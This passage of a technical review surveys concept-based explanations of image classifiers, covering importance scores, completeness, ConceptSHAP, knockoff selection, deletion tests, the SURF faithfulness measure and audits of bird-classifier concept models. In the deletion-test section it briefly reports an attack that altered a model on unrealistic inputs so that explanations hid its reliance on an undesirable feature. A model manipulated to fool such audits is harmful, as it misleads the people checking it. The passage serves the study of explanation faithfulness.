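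The gradient alone does not measure how much of the concept is present, so it would still be 4 for tyre in a patch of pure tarmac. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Replacing $(4, 0)$ with $(1, 0)$ changes the coefficient to 3 and the gradient to 1, while the contribution stays at 3.

The Sobol indices show that tyre matters far more than tarmac, but they don't show that tarmac lowers the score. They also exaggerate the difference, because variance depends on the square of a contribution. Tyre's contribution is six times as large as tarmac's, but its Sobol index is 36 times as large.

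TCAV loses the most information. With a linear last layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so a concept's TCAV score can only be 1 or 0. If the first class weight falls from 1 to 0.01, the tyre concept's contribution falls from 3 to 0.03, but its TCAV score is still 1. TCAV therefore cannot rank the concepts that raise the class score at this layer, because they all score 1. At earlier layers the gradient varies between images, so scores between 0 and 1 are possible.

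### When concepts interact

The formulas can disagree when $h$ is not linear. Suppose a network can recognise a police van from either a police logo or blue lights, and having both adds nothing. Its score might be $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the coefficients for the logo and the lights. In a photograph that shows both clearly, both coefficients are 1 and the score is 1.

Occlusion gives both concepts zero, because removing either one leaves the score at 1. Gradient times input also gives both zero, because a tiny change in either coefficient has no effect. Integrated gradients gives each concept 0.5, because the score rises until both coefficients reach half their values and is flat after that. The total Sobol index is 0.6 for each concept. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the concepts.

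Occlusion correctly shows that the network can make its prediction for this photograph without the logo, and integrated gradients correctly shows that the score depends on having at least one of the two concepts. But someone who looked only at the occlusion scores would conclude that neither concept matters.

### Which score is best, and at which layer

To compare importance scores, Fel, Boutin and colleagues adapted three tests from research on saliency maps:

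- *Deletion* removes concepts from an image in order of importance by setting their coefficients to zero. With a good ranking, the class score falls quickly.
- *Insertion* starts with all coefficients at zero and restores the most important concepts first, so the score should rise quickly.
- *μFidelity* removes random groups of concepts and calculates the correlation between the change in the class score and the total importance assigned to the group.

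Four methods provably achieve the best possible result on all three tests at the second-to-last layer: gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages the class score over random masks that leave the concept untouched. The proof depends on the class score being a sum in which each concept adds $z_i\,(d_i \cdot w)$, where $w$ contains the class weights. Removing the largest contributions first therefore lowers the score as fast as possible, so any method that ranks the concepts in this order is optimal for deletion and insertion.

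Sobol indices are not on the list, and their lack of sign can explain why. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, −2 and 1 to a score of 2. Removing them in the order 3, 1, −2 takes the score to −1, then −2, then 0. Sobol indices ignore sign, so they rank the concepts 3, −2, 1, and removing them in that order takes the score to −1, then 1, then 0.

This theorem is limited because the tests remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, which is also how occlusion defines importance, and at a linear layer the other three methods give the same ranking as occlusion. The theorem shows that these methods correctly rank a given set of concepts by their effect on the logit, but not that the concepts are meaningful or that the dictionary includes all the important ones.

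The accompanying benchmark compared eight methods at four depths of a ResNet50 and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. The paper plots the results as curves, without numerical scores. On all three tests, the average performance of the eight methods improved toward the end of the network. Fel, Boutin and colleagues therefore use NMF on the second-to-last layer with integrated gradients for the rest of their work.

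Contributions are harder to measure in earlier layers, partly because a concept's effect there can depend on which other concepts are present, as with the logo and the lights. Another reason, according to Fel, Picard and colleagues, is that the gradients of large networks are noisy, and directional derivatives become noisier the farther the layer is from the output. They chose Sobol indices for CRAFT partly because the indices use only the network's outputs.

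The paper that proposed ranking concepts by Sobol index compared this with ranking them by TCAV score on more than 100,000 images. The Sobol ranking gave steeper deletion and insertion curves, even when NMF was replaced with other factorizations, including PCA. This is good evidence against using TCAV to rank concepts, but TCAV is a weak baseline near the output, where many concepts can get the same score. The comparison does not show that Sobol indices are better than simple occlusion.

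Computation also matters with large dictionaries. Gradient times input needs one forward and one backward pass through the upper part of the network, regardless of the number of concepts. Occlusion needs an extra forward pass for each concept. Sobol indices need roughly 800 forward passes per image with CRAFT's usual settings and 25 concepts, and this grows in proportion to the number of concepts.

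### From one image to a class

Apart from TCAV, the scores above apply to individual images. Averaging them over a class can hide that the network recognises some lemons by their peel and others by the shape of a slice. Fel, Boutin and colleagues therefore find the most important concept in each image and summarise the class with two numbers for each concept. *Prevalence* is how often the concept is the most important, and *reliability* is the network's accuracy on the images where it is.

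For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A concept that looked like a pile of round, yellow objects was much less reliable. The network correctly classified only 40% of the images where that concept was the most important. This is a correlation, so the concept may mislead the network, or pictures of piles of fruit may just be hard to classify for other reasons.

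### A network whose contributions add up at every layer

Another solution is to change the network so that its score is always a sum of concept contributions. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this by combining sparse autoencoders with *B-cos* layers, which replace the usual layers of a neural network. For an input $x$ and a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

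$$(\hat w \cdot x)\,\big|\cos(\hat w, x)\big|^{B-1} .$$

For any particular input, the cosine factor is a fixed number, so the unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that change from one input to the next. A stack of such layers has the same property. FaCT inserts an SAE without encoder biases at a chosen layer and passes only the reconstructed activation to the later layers, so the logit is exactly the sum of the contributions of the SAE's concepts. For one picture of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the logit.

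Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that adding the SAE lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks. They ran the deletion test on 50 classes with eight images each. Removing concepts in the order of FaCT's contributions lowered both the logit and the accuracy faster than ordering them by plain gradients or Sobol indices, especially at earlier layers.

Part of the steep fall at earlier layers came from deleting a few concepts that were active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation. When they repeated the test without deleting them, the sudden fall disappeared, but FaCT's ranking was still the best of the three.

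The comparison was limited, however. The dictionaries had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, so even a reduced version of the Sobol calculation, with an eighth of CRAFT's usual number of samples, took more than 32,000 forward passes per image. Using so few samples probably makes the calculation less accurate. The test also left out gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, three of the four methods that are optimal at a linear layer.

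Even when the contributions sum exactly to the logit, removing a concept does not necessarily change the logit by the amount of its contribution. Consider a single B-cos unit with $B = 2$, weights $(1, 0)$ and input $(3, 4)$. The cosine is 0.6, so the output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. The first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0, yet removing the second raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The sum correctly describes the calculation for the original input, but the unit's effective weights depend on both inputs.

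### Completeness: how much the whole set explains

Every score so far takes the set of concepts as given and cannot show whether an important one is missing. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore propose a score for the whole set. *Completeness* measures how much of the network's accuracy someone could recover from the concept scores alone:

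$$\eta = \frac{\displaystyle \sup_g \, P\big[\,y = \arg\max_k h_k(g(v(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{\displaystyle P\big[\,y = \arg\max_k f_k(x)\,\big] - a_r} .$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $f$ is the whole network, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $v(x)$ contains the concept scores, which measure how closely each part of the input matches each concept direction. The function $g$ turns these scores back into an activation, which passes through the unchanged upper part of the network, $h$. The symbol $\sup_g$ means that the definition uses the best possible $g$. Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network with 500 hidden units as $g$.

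Suppose a network has 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes, and the concept scores alone give 70%. Random guessing gives 10%, so completeness is $(0.7 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.75$. MCD's weight-based completeness is a different quantity.

Yeh and colleagues use an extreme example to show that concepts can be important in combination. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an odd number of its concepts are present and 0 otherwise, and each concept is independently present half the time. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can do no better than guess, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. TCAV may miss such concepts because each one raises the output in half the images and lowers it in the other half, so its effect has no consistent direction.

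Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar suggest that users who get a low completeness score should label more concepts that might be relevant. If completeness is high but people can't make sense of the concepts, the network may be relying on something that is hard to put into words.

A high score can be misleading because it compares accuracies, not individual predictions. If two systems are each right 90% of the time, the score can be 1 even if they make different mistakes. Also, because $g$ is trained, it can learn to combine the concept scores in ways that the original network does not. Yeh and colleagues keep $h$ fixed so that the measure depends on the original network, but this only partly solves the problem, since $g$ can do much of the computation before $h$ receives its input.

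Training $g$ can also be slow. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula that avoids it when there is one concept that is either present or absent and the model has only two outputs, +1 and −1. The accuracy term is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell \in \{-1, 1\}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\,\big| \, P(c(x) = \ell) ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output and $c(x)$ is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. If the concept is present in half the images, and the model outputs +1 for 90% of those and for 20% of the rest, the two averages are 0.8 and −0.6. The formula gives $0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.85$, which is how often someone could guess the output by checking only whether the concept is present.

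#### Finding concepts that are complete

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to discover concepts. They train the concept directions and $g$ together to recover the correct labels, with an extra term that keeps each concept close to its best-matching patches and different from the other concepts. They tested this method on artificial images with up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels, and asked 20 people to name the shape each discovered concept represented. People identified all five relevant shapes with this method, and an average of 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with K-means and 3.0 with a version of ACE that used patches instead of segments.

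The test favours a method that uses the labels, because PCA and K-means find patterns that recur in the activations, whether or not they affect the prediction. But the method uses the labels because concepts that help to predict are more useful for explaining predictions than concepts that only describe the image.

### ConceptSHAP: dividing completeness among concepts

Once a set of concepts has a completeness score, ConceptSHAP divides it among them. It uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing a team's result among its members. For each concept $c_i$ in a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, it averages the gain in completeness from adding $c_i$ to every possible subset $S$ of the others:

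$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big] .$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the concepts in $S$ come before $c_i$ when all of them are added in random order.

With two concepts there are two orders. Suppose completeness is 0.6 with tyres alone, 0.5 with the police logo alone, 0.8 with both and 0 with neither. Tyres add 0.6 if they come first and $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ if they come second, so their ConceptSHAP value is the average, 0.45. The logo adds 0.5 or 0.2, which averages 0.35. The two values add up to 0.8, the completeness with both concepts. If we measured only the loss from removing each concept from the full set, we would get 0.3 and 0.2, and information that both concepts provide would not count towards either.

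Yeh and colleagues show that this is the only way of dividing completeness that satisfies four conditions:

- the values add up to the completeness of the whole set;
- two concepts that always add the same amount have the same value;
- a concept that never adds anything has a value of zero;
- if a completeness measure is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

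The last condition makes it possible to calculate values for each class separately and combine them into an overall value. In an experiment with 50 kinds of animal, a concept representing grass was important for predicting squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

The computation grows quickly with the number of concepts, because every subset needs its own completeness score. Four concepts have 16 subsets, but the 53 concepts in the animal experiment have about 9 quadrillion, so anyone using that many has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

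#### Important to accuracy, or to the score?

An experiment on film reviews shows the difference between a concept's contribution to completeness and its effect on the model's output. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts, with a completeness of 0.97, in a network that classified reviews as positive or negative. They appended five short phrases typical of one concept to every test review and recorded the average prediction, which was 0.516 without the additions.

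| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Concept 1 had by far the largest effect on the prediction, but concept 2 had the highest ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps to identify mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. If so, the two results are consistent, because a concept can strongly affect a few predictions and still matter less to overall accuracy.

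The four values add up to 0.90, but the first condition requires 0.97. Errors in training $g$ for the different subsets could cause this gap. The gap is large enough to matter because the values for concepts 1 and 2 differ by only 0.026.

### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Among dozens of concepts, some will probably look important by chance. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selected concepts that are unimportant.

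Their method gives every concept a decoy, called a *knockoff*. The decoys have the same statistical relationships with one another and with the other concepts as the originals do, so swapping a concept with its decoy leaves the overall distribution of the concept scores unchanged. But the algorithm generates them without looking at the labels, so they contain no extra information about the label. The selection then has three steps:

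1. Fit a linear model that predicts the label from all $p$ concepts and their $p$ decoys, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero.
2. For each concept, calculate $W_j = |b_j| - |b_{j+p}|$, the size of its weight minus the size of its decoy's weight.
3. Select every concept with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + |\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}|}{|\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}|} \le q .$$

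An unimportant concept is as likely to score below its decoy as above it. The number of concepts that score at least $\tau$ below their decoys therefore estimates how many score at least $\tau$ above them by chance. If 20 concepts score at least $\tau$ above their decoys and one scores at least $\tau$ below, the fraction is $(1 + 1)/20 = 0.1$, which just meets a target of $q = 0.1$. Because 1 is always added to the numerator, the method can only meet this target by selecting at least ten concepts, and otherwise it selects none. That is a serious restriction for a class that depends on only three or four.

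Nobody knows which concepts truly matter in a real dataset, so Xu and colleagues generated labels from a few randomly chosen concepts plus noise. The concepts came from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Over ten trials, knockoffs kept the false discovery rate below the target of 0.1, both for concepts learned from the attribute labels and for concepts discovered without them. Choosing every concept with a nonzero weight in an ordinary penalised model gave a rate above the target in most cases. Knockoffs also found more of the truly important concepts as the signal became stronger.

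With real labels, the method selected more than 80% of the concepts. This is consistent with the guarantee, which counts a concept as unimportant only if its true weight is exactly zero, so selecting a concept with a tiny weight is still a correct discovery. For coloured pictures of handwritten digits, the method selected colour and brightness, which should be irrelevant to identifying the digit. Xu and colleagues therefore added a penalty while learning the concepts, to encourage the label to depend on fewer of them. The method then left out colour and brightness but kept the shape and width of the digits. However, the penalty changes the concepts themselves, so it can't be used when testing concepts that another method has already found.

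The guarantee also applies to a linear model that predicts labels from concepts, not to the calculation inside an existing network. A concept may be related to the label even if the network doesn't use it. Replacing the labels with the network's own predictions would make the test reflect the network's behavior more closely, but the linear model could still miss concepts that matter only in combination.

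## Whether predictions change when concepts are removed or added

A concept's importance score implies how the network's output would change if the concept were missing. Researchers can check this with deletion and insertion tests on either the image or the network's activations.

### ACE's deletion, insertion and stitching tests

Ghorbani and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images from the 100 classes they had explained. They cut each image into segments as ACE does and assigned each segment to the concept whose examples had the most similar activations. They then removed or added concepts one at a time, starting with the most important.

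With only the top five concepts added, the network's accuracy was "within 80% of the original accuracy", which presumably means at least 80% of the original. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

As controls, they repeated both tests with the concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance, and plotted the results without giving numbers. Controls are essential here because a network will misclassify almost any photograph if enough of it is grey, and ACE's test removes a concept by painting its pixels grey, according to Kumar and Ahuja's 2026 comparison of such tests, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. The random order controls for the number of concepts removed but not for their area. If important concepts tend to cover more of the image than unimportant ones, removing them first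 also hides more pixels. The later comparison with HU-MCD also calls for caution, because ACE's order was hardly better than random when the researchers revealed concepts in a hidden image.

In a third experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the network could recognize a class from its concepts without the object's normal structure. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network correctly classified more than 80% of these images for 20 of the classes, including zebra and liner, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. The paper gives the chance level as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%, which is still far below 40%.

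These results show that the network can recognise some classes from scattered pieces. Ghorbani and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that image classifiers rely heavily on texture and small local features. But the results don't show that the network relies on the same pieces in ordinary photographs. A photograph of a zebra also contains legs, an outline and perhaps a savannah, and the network may use all of them even if the stripes alone would be enough. The stitched images are also an easy test in one respect, because the network must assign every image to one of 1,000 classes, with no option for "none of these". A few patches of zebra skin may be enough for it to predict "zebra" because nothing else in the image supports another class. Stitching together unimportant concepts from the same class would have been a useful control, but Ghorbani and colleagues do not report doing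 this.

### Problems with deletion tests

If accuracy falls after a concept is deleted, the concept may have been important, or the altered image may be unlike anything the network saw in training. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews attempts to separate these causes. One of them, ROAR, retrains the network on altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. A separate problem is that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class, as when a grey patch is shaped like a fish. A later method, ROAD, addresses this by filling the area with estimated pixels, and it needs no retraining.

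Deleting a concept inside the network avoids grey patches, but Kumar and Ahuja argue that the same difficulties remain. For example, setting a coefficient to zero may not remove the concept cleanly. In the earlier example of a layer with two numbers, the directions for tyre and tarmac were $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0.87)$, so a patch with equal amounts of both has the activation $(0.5, 0.87)$. Setting the tyre coefficient to zero leaves $(-0.5, 0.87)$. A later unit that detects tyres by taking the dot product with $(1, 0)$ would then get −0.5, whereas it would get 0 for a patch with no tyre and no tarmac.

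The altered activation may also be one that no real image produces, and a network can behave unpredictably on such activations. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers exploited this by changing how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs. The change hid the model's dependence on an undesirable feature, which it still used on realistic inputs.

Recent papers still use deletion, with controls of varying quality. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the three concepts that contribute most to each prediction with removing three chosen at random from those that contribute positively. ImageNet accuracy fell to 12.87% in the first case and 47.80% in the second. The difference of about 35 percentage points is better evidence for the ranking of concepts than either figure alone. It may understate the ranking's value, because some random choices will have included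 important concepts.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) uses a much weaker test. CLIP is a model that represents images and captions in the same activation space and can classify a picture by finding the closest caption. The paper's method rebuilds CLIP's class score as a sum of concept contributions, $f = \sum_j s_j$. To test the top $n$ concepts, it subtracts their contributions and measures the drop in the score:

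$$f - f' = f - \Big(f - \sum_{j \in \text{top } n} s_j\Big) = \sum_{j \in \text{top } n} s_j .$$

The drop is therefore just the sum of the contributions that produced the ranking. It would be large for any concepts with large scores, even if CLIP's own score did not depend on them.

Deletion and insertion can also give different results for a legitimate reason. *FACE* notes that adding a few key concepts can restore accuracy even when removing them does not fully disrupt the predictions. For example, the network can recognise the police van discussed earlier from either its logo or its blue lights.

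Copying the concept coefficients from another real input avoids having to choose a value for "absent". *Why Fake?* (2026) does this with deepfake detectors. It splits each internal representation into a concept-neutral part and a list of coefficients, combines the neutral part from a source image with the coefficients from a target image, and feeds the result into the classifier. If the concepts control the decision, the prediction should match the one for the target. Although both parts come from real inputs, the combination may be unusual.

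### SURF: can the explanation reproduce the output?

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable and return to the definition of faithfulness. If an explanation contains what the network used, someone should be able to calculate the network's output from it. The rule for doing so is called a *surrogate*. For an explanation $E(x)$, a surrogate $s$ and a measure of error $d$, unfaithfulness is the total error over all inputs:

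$$\int d\big(f(x),\, s(E(x))\big)\, dx .$$

The choice of surrogate matters a great deal. A powerful one can compensate for a poor explanation by doing most of the work itself.

Two earlier tests also used surrogates. ICE's check used rebuilt activations, and the completeness score behind ConceptSHAP used a trained network. Kumar and Ahuja object that these calculations are too complicated for a reader to follow. They also point out that neither surrogate uses the importance scores shown to the reader, so false scores would go unnoticed, and that both tests measure errors only for the predicted or correct class.

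Their alternative is *Surrogate Faithfulness* (SURF). It multiplies each concept coefficient by its stated importance and adds up the results. For class $c$, with coefficients $z_{ck}$ and importances $\alpha_{ck}$, the surrogate's logit is

$$\hat y_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{ck}\, z_{ck},$$

plus the constant from the network's final layer. Nothing in this formula needs training. SURF then reports two errors. The logit error is the average absolute difference between $\hat y_c$ and the network's logit over all images and classes. The probability error converts both sets of logits into probabilities and takes half the sum of the differences:

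$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |p_c - \hat p_c| .$$

If the network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the surrogate assigns 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the error is $(0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3$. This error can range from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja use both logits and probabilities because logits have no fixed scale and probabilities mostly reflect the top class.

#### Can the measures recognise a bad explanation?

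To test the measures, they made three explanations of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 object classes in the Caltech-101 dataset. The first was exact, because its concepts and importances came directly from the weights of the final layer. The second had the same concepts but random importances, and the third had random concepts and random importances. The first three columns below show how often each surrogate and the network chose the same class.

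| | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | SURF | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact explanation | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate predicted the same class as the network for 97.6% of images even when the concepts were random. A hundred random directions carry a lot of information about an activation, and a trained network can learn to decode it. This is strong evidence that meaningless concepts can get high completeness scores.

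The 9.0% for the exact explanation is less convincing. Each concept coefficient there is the class's logit divided by a fixed number, so a network with 500 hidden units should be able to recover the class. The training probably failed, and if so, the figure is weak evidence about the surrogate.

ICE's surrogate missed the random importances because it never uses them. But Kumar and Ahuja's complaint that it is too complicated is weaker at the final layer, which is linear. If $w_c$ contains the class weights and $d_{ck}$ is a concept direction, the logit of the rebuilt activation is

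$$w_c \cdot \sum_k z_{ck}\, d_{ck} = \sum_k z_{ck}\,(w_c \cdot d_{ck}),$$

again leaving out the constant. This is the SURF formula with the importance set to $w_c \cdot d_{ck}$. The main difference between the two tests is therefore whether the importance given to the reader is the weight that the network actually applies.

#### The scores of seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. CDISCO, the only method not described earlier, finds directions with singular value decomposition, which is related to PCA. The last row repeats the random explanation for comparison, but with only one concept per class.

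| | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The SAE did best, but even its explanation put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT was no better than the random explanation on the two error measures.

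CRAFT's surrogate still chose the network's class for 90.6% of the images, so part of the problem may be the units of its importance scores. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, and Kumar and Ahuja calculated ICE's importances with TCAV. Neither score is meant to be a weight in a sum. In the earlier example of a patch with tyre and tarmac, the coefficients were 0.75 and 0.25 and the logit was 2.5. Using the TCAV scores of 1 and 0 as weights gives 0.75, and using the Sobol indices of 0.97 and 0.03 gives about 0.74. The SURF error would therefore be large even though the concepts are perfect.

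MCD and HU-MCD did not have this disadvantage, because Kumar and Ahuja used the network's weights along each concept direction as the importances. Doing the same for ICE and CRAFT would show how much of their error comes from the concepts and how much from the scores, but the published results don't include this comparison. They do show that a reader shouldn't treat a TCAV score or a Sobol index as a contribution to the logit.

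Kumar and Ahuja attribute the errors mainly to class-specific concepts. SURF requires a logit for every class, so it applies the concepts for one class, such as "piano", to images of all the others, even though those concepts were found only in pictures of pianos. This is a weakness if the explanation is supposed to cover the whole output, but it matters less if the goal is only to explain why the network recognised a piano. The SAE's concepts come from all the classes together, which may be why it did best.

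The SAE did not always lead. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), an online version of the paper with a supplement, includes the same test on two older networks. On VGG11, the SAE's surrogate matched the network's top class for 62.4% of images, compared with 93.7% for ICE. On a task of predicting face attributes, MCD matched 96.6% of the network's answers, compared with 81.9% for the SAE.

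Adding concepts reliably helped only MCD and HU-MCD, and their improvement soon levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many, which qualifies its advantage in the deletion tests. SURF works only at a linear final layer, so it cannot assess the earlier layers where contributions are hardest to measure.

### Finding the smallest sets of concepts that matter

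SURF and most deletion tests score each concept separately, which works badly when a prediction depends on a combination of concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for sets of concepts instead. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no concept can be left out of it, so one image may have many such sets of different sizes.

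Suppose the police van with a logo and blue lights is parked on asphalt. There are two abductive explanations, {logo} and {lights}, and one contrastive explanation, {logo, lights}. Occlusion gave both concepts a score of zero, but these sets show that either one is enough for the prediction.

Strictly, a set is sufficient only if the prediction holds for every combination of the other concepts. With a vocabulary of 200 concepts and a set of two, that means $2^{198}$ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original prediction. They can then check a set by running the network's upper part once, with all the other concepts erased. The assumption would fail if restoring the asphalt turned "police van" into "road". They report experiments that support the assumption, but the method guarantees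 a correct answer only if it holds.

Each kind of explanation can also be used to find the other. Every abductive set must share at least one concept with every contrastive set, because otherwise erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set untouched. One of the three search algorithms uses this rule to propose new candidates. Another tries every set of up to two concepts, and the third checks whether explanations found for one image also work for others.

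The concepts here come from words rather than from clustering or factoring. Canizales and colleagues use CLIP to turn captions about "harbour" or "forest" into directions. They then learn a linear map from the activations of the network they are explaining to CLIP's space, and another one back. To erase a concept, they compare three procedures:

- *Ortho* makes the activation perpendicular to the erased concept while keeping its dot products with the other concepts.
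- *SPLiCE* rewrites the activation as a sum of a few concepts and leaves out the erased one.
- *LEACE* uses labelled examples to change the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

Erasing one concept while preserving the others can require a large change. For example, if two concepts have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation is $(2, 1)$, Ortho has to move the activation to $(2, -1.5)$ to erase the second concept and keep the first at 2. The activation moves by 2.5, which is more than its original length, so the earlier worry about unrealistic activations applies here too.

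The experiments used five classifiers and two datasets, one of everyday objects and animals and the other of satellite images. Each search explained a *behaviour*, such as correctly recognising ships or mistaking lakes for pasture. {Harbour} was sufficient for some ship predictions, and {forest} for some deer predictions. For each of the four behaviours in the main results, at least one erasure procedure gave five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger sets.

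Coverage is high partly because there are so many explanations to choose from. For correctly recognised cars, one search with Ortho found an average of about 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive sets per image. Canizales and colleagues also excluded images for which the procedure changed the prediction before erasing anything, so the coverage figures apply only to images on which the method works. Individual explanations covered a much smaller share of the images when the researchers mixed several behaviours together. This is better evidence for the explanations than high coverage, because it suggests that the sets are specific to the behaviour.

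Some of the sets make little sense. One of the most common explanations for recognising farmland with annual crops was {fairy}, and one for ships combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. Such sets may appear because the network relies on a spurious pattern, but also because the map into CLIP's space is inaccurate or the direction for "sausage" responds to something long and narrow. Canizales and colleagues suggest that poor maps could explain why VGG19 had more implausible explanations than the other networks.

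### What concept scores contain in bird classifiers

A direction called "sausage" may not measure sausages. The same problem can arise in concept bottleneck models, even though people label their concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the concept scores in these models measure what their names suggest. CUB, the standard test for these models, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

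In the usual version of CUB, every image of a species has the same 112 concept labels, which come from a majority vote over the annotations of that species. If most cardinals have visible red wings, even a photograph that shows only a cardinal's head is labelled "red wing". The species-level labels match the annotations of individual images in only about 82% of cases, so a model that predicted exactly what annotators saw in each image would be about 82% accurate on them. The models that Saralajew and colleagues trained reached about 95%, which suggests that they recognise the species and predict its typical concepts.

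Next, they trained classifiers to predict the species from each image's annotations alone. The best reached 37.5%, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, because a single worker annotated each image and a photograph can show degrees of colour or shape that a yes-or-no label loses. But the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the remaining accuracy comes from.

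Some of the extra information bypasses the concept scores. A *concept embedding model* represents each concept with a list of numbers and predicts the label from those lists, but users see only one score per concept. With concept labels for individual images, this model identified 67.5% of the species, while a linear classifier using only its visible scores identified 52.2%. A classifier using the hidden lists identified 68.6%, so the lists contained the information missing from the scores. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the difference was only about one percentage point, which means that most of the extra information was in the scores themselves.

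Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each concept score could use by replacing ResNet50 with BagNet, a network that processes small patches separately. They trained BagNet on the species-level labels.

| | Accuracy on concepts | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
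| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the concept scores contained roughly as much species information as the annotations. BagNet also predicts the concepts less accurately, which may explain part of the fall from 72%. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network may alter more than the patch size. Training the 33-pixel model to predict species and concepts together raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

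Even with small patches, the model often used the wrong part of the bird. With species-level labels, the strongest patch was near the correct place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is often enough to identify a species, so the model used it to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. With labels for each image, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

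In a final deletion test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, and compared the result with blurring a random area or an unrelated part. In the 33-pixel model, blurring the correct part lowered the concept score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a random blur lowered it by about 0.08. In the concept embedding model, the drop was 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for a random blur. Blurring the part still changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the prediction depended on that part even though the score a user would inspect barely changed.

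This also affects the claim that users can correct a model's concepts. If the score for "curved beak" partly encodes the species, a user who changes it after looking at the beak also unintentionally changes the model's information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly. Higher accuracy after correction would be weak evidence on CUB if the corrections came from the species-level labels, because a full set of those labels identifies the species.

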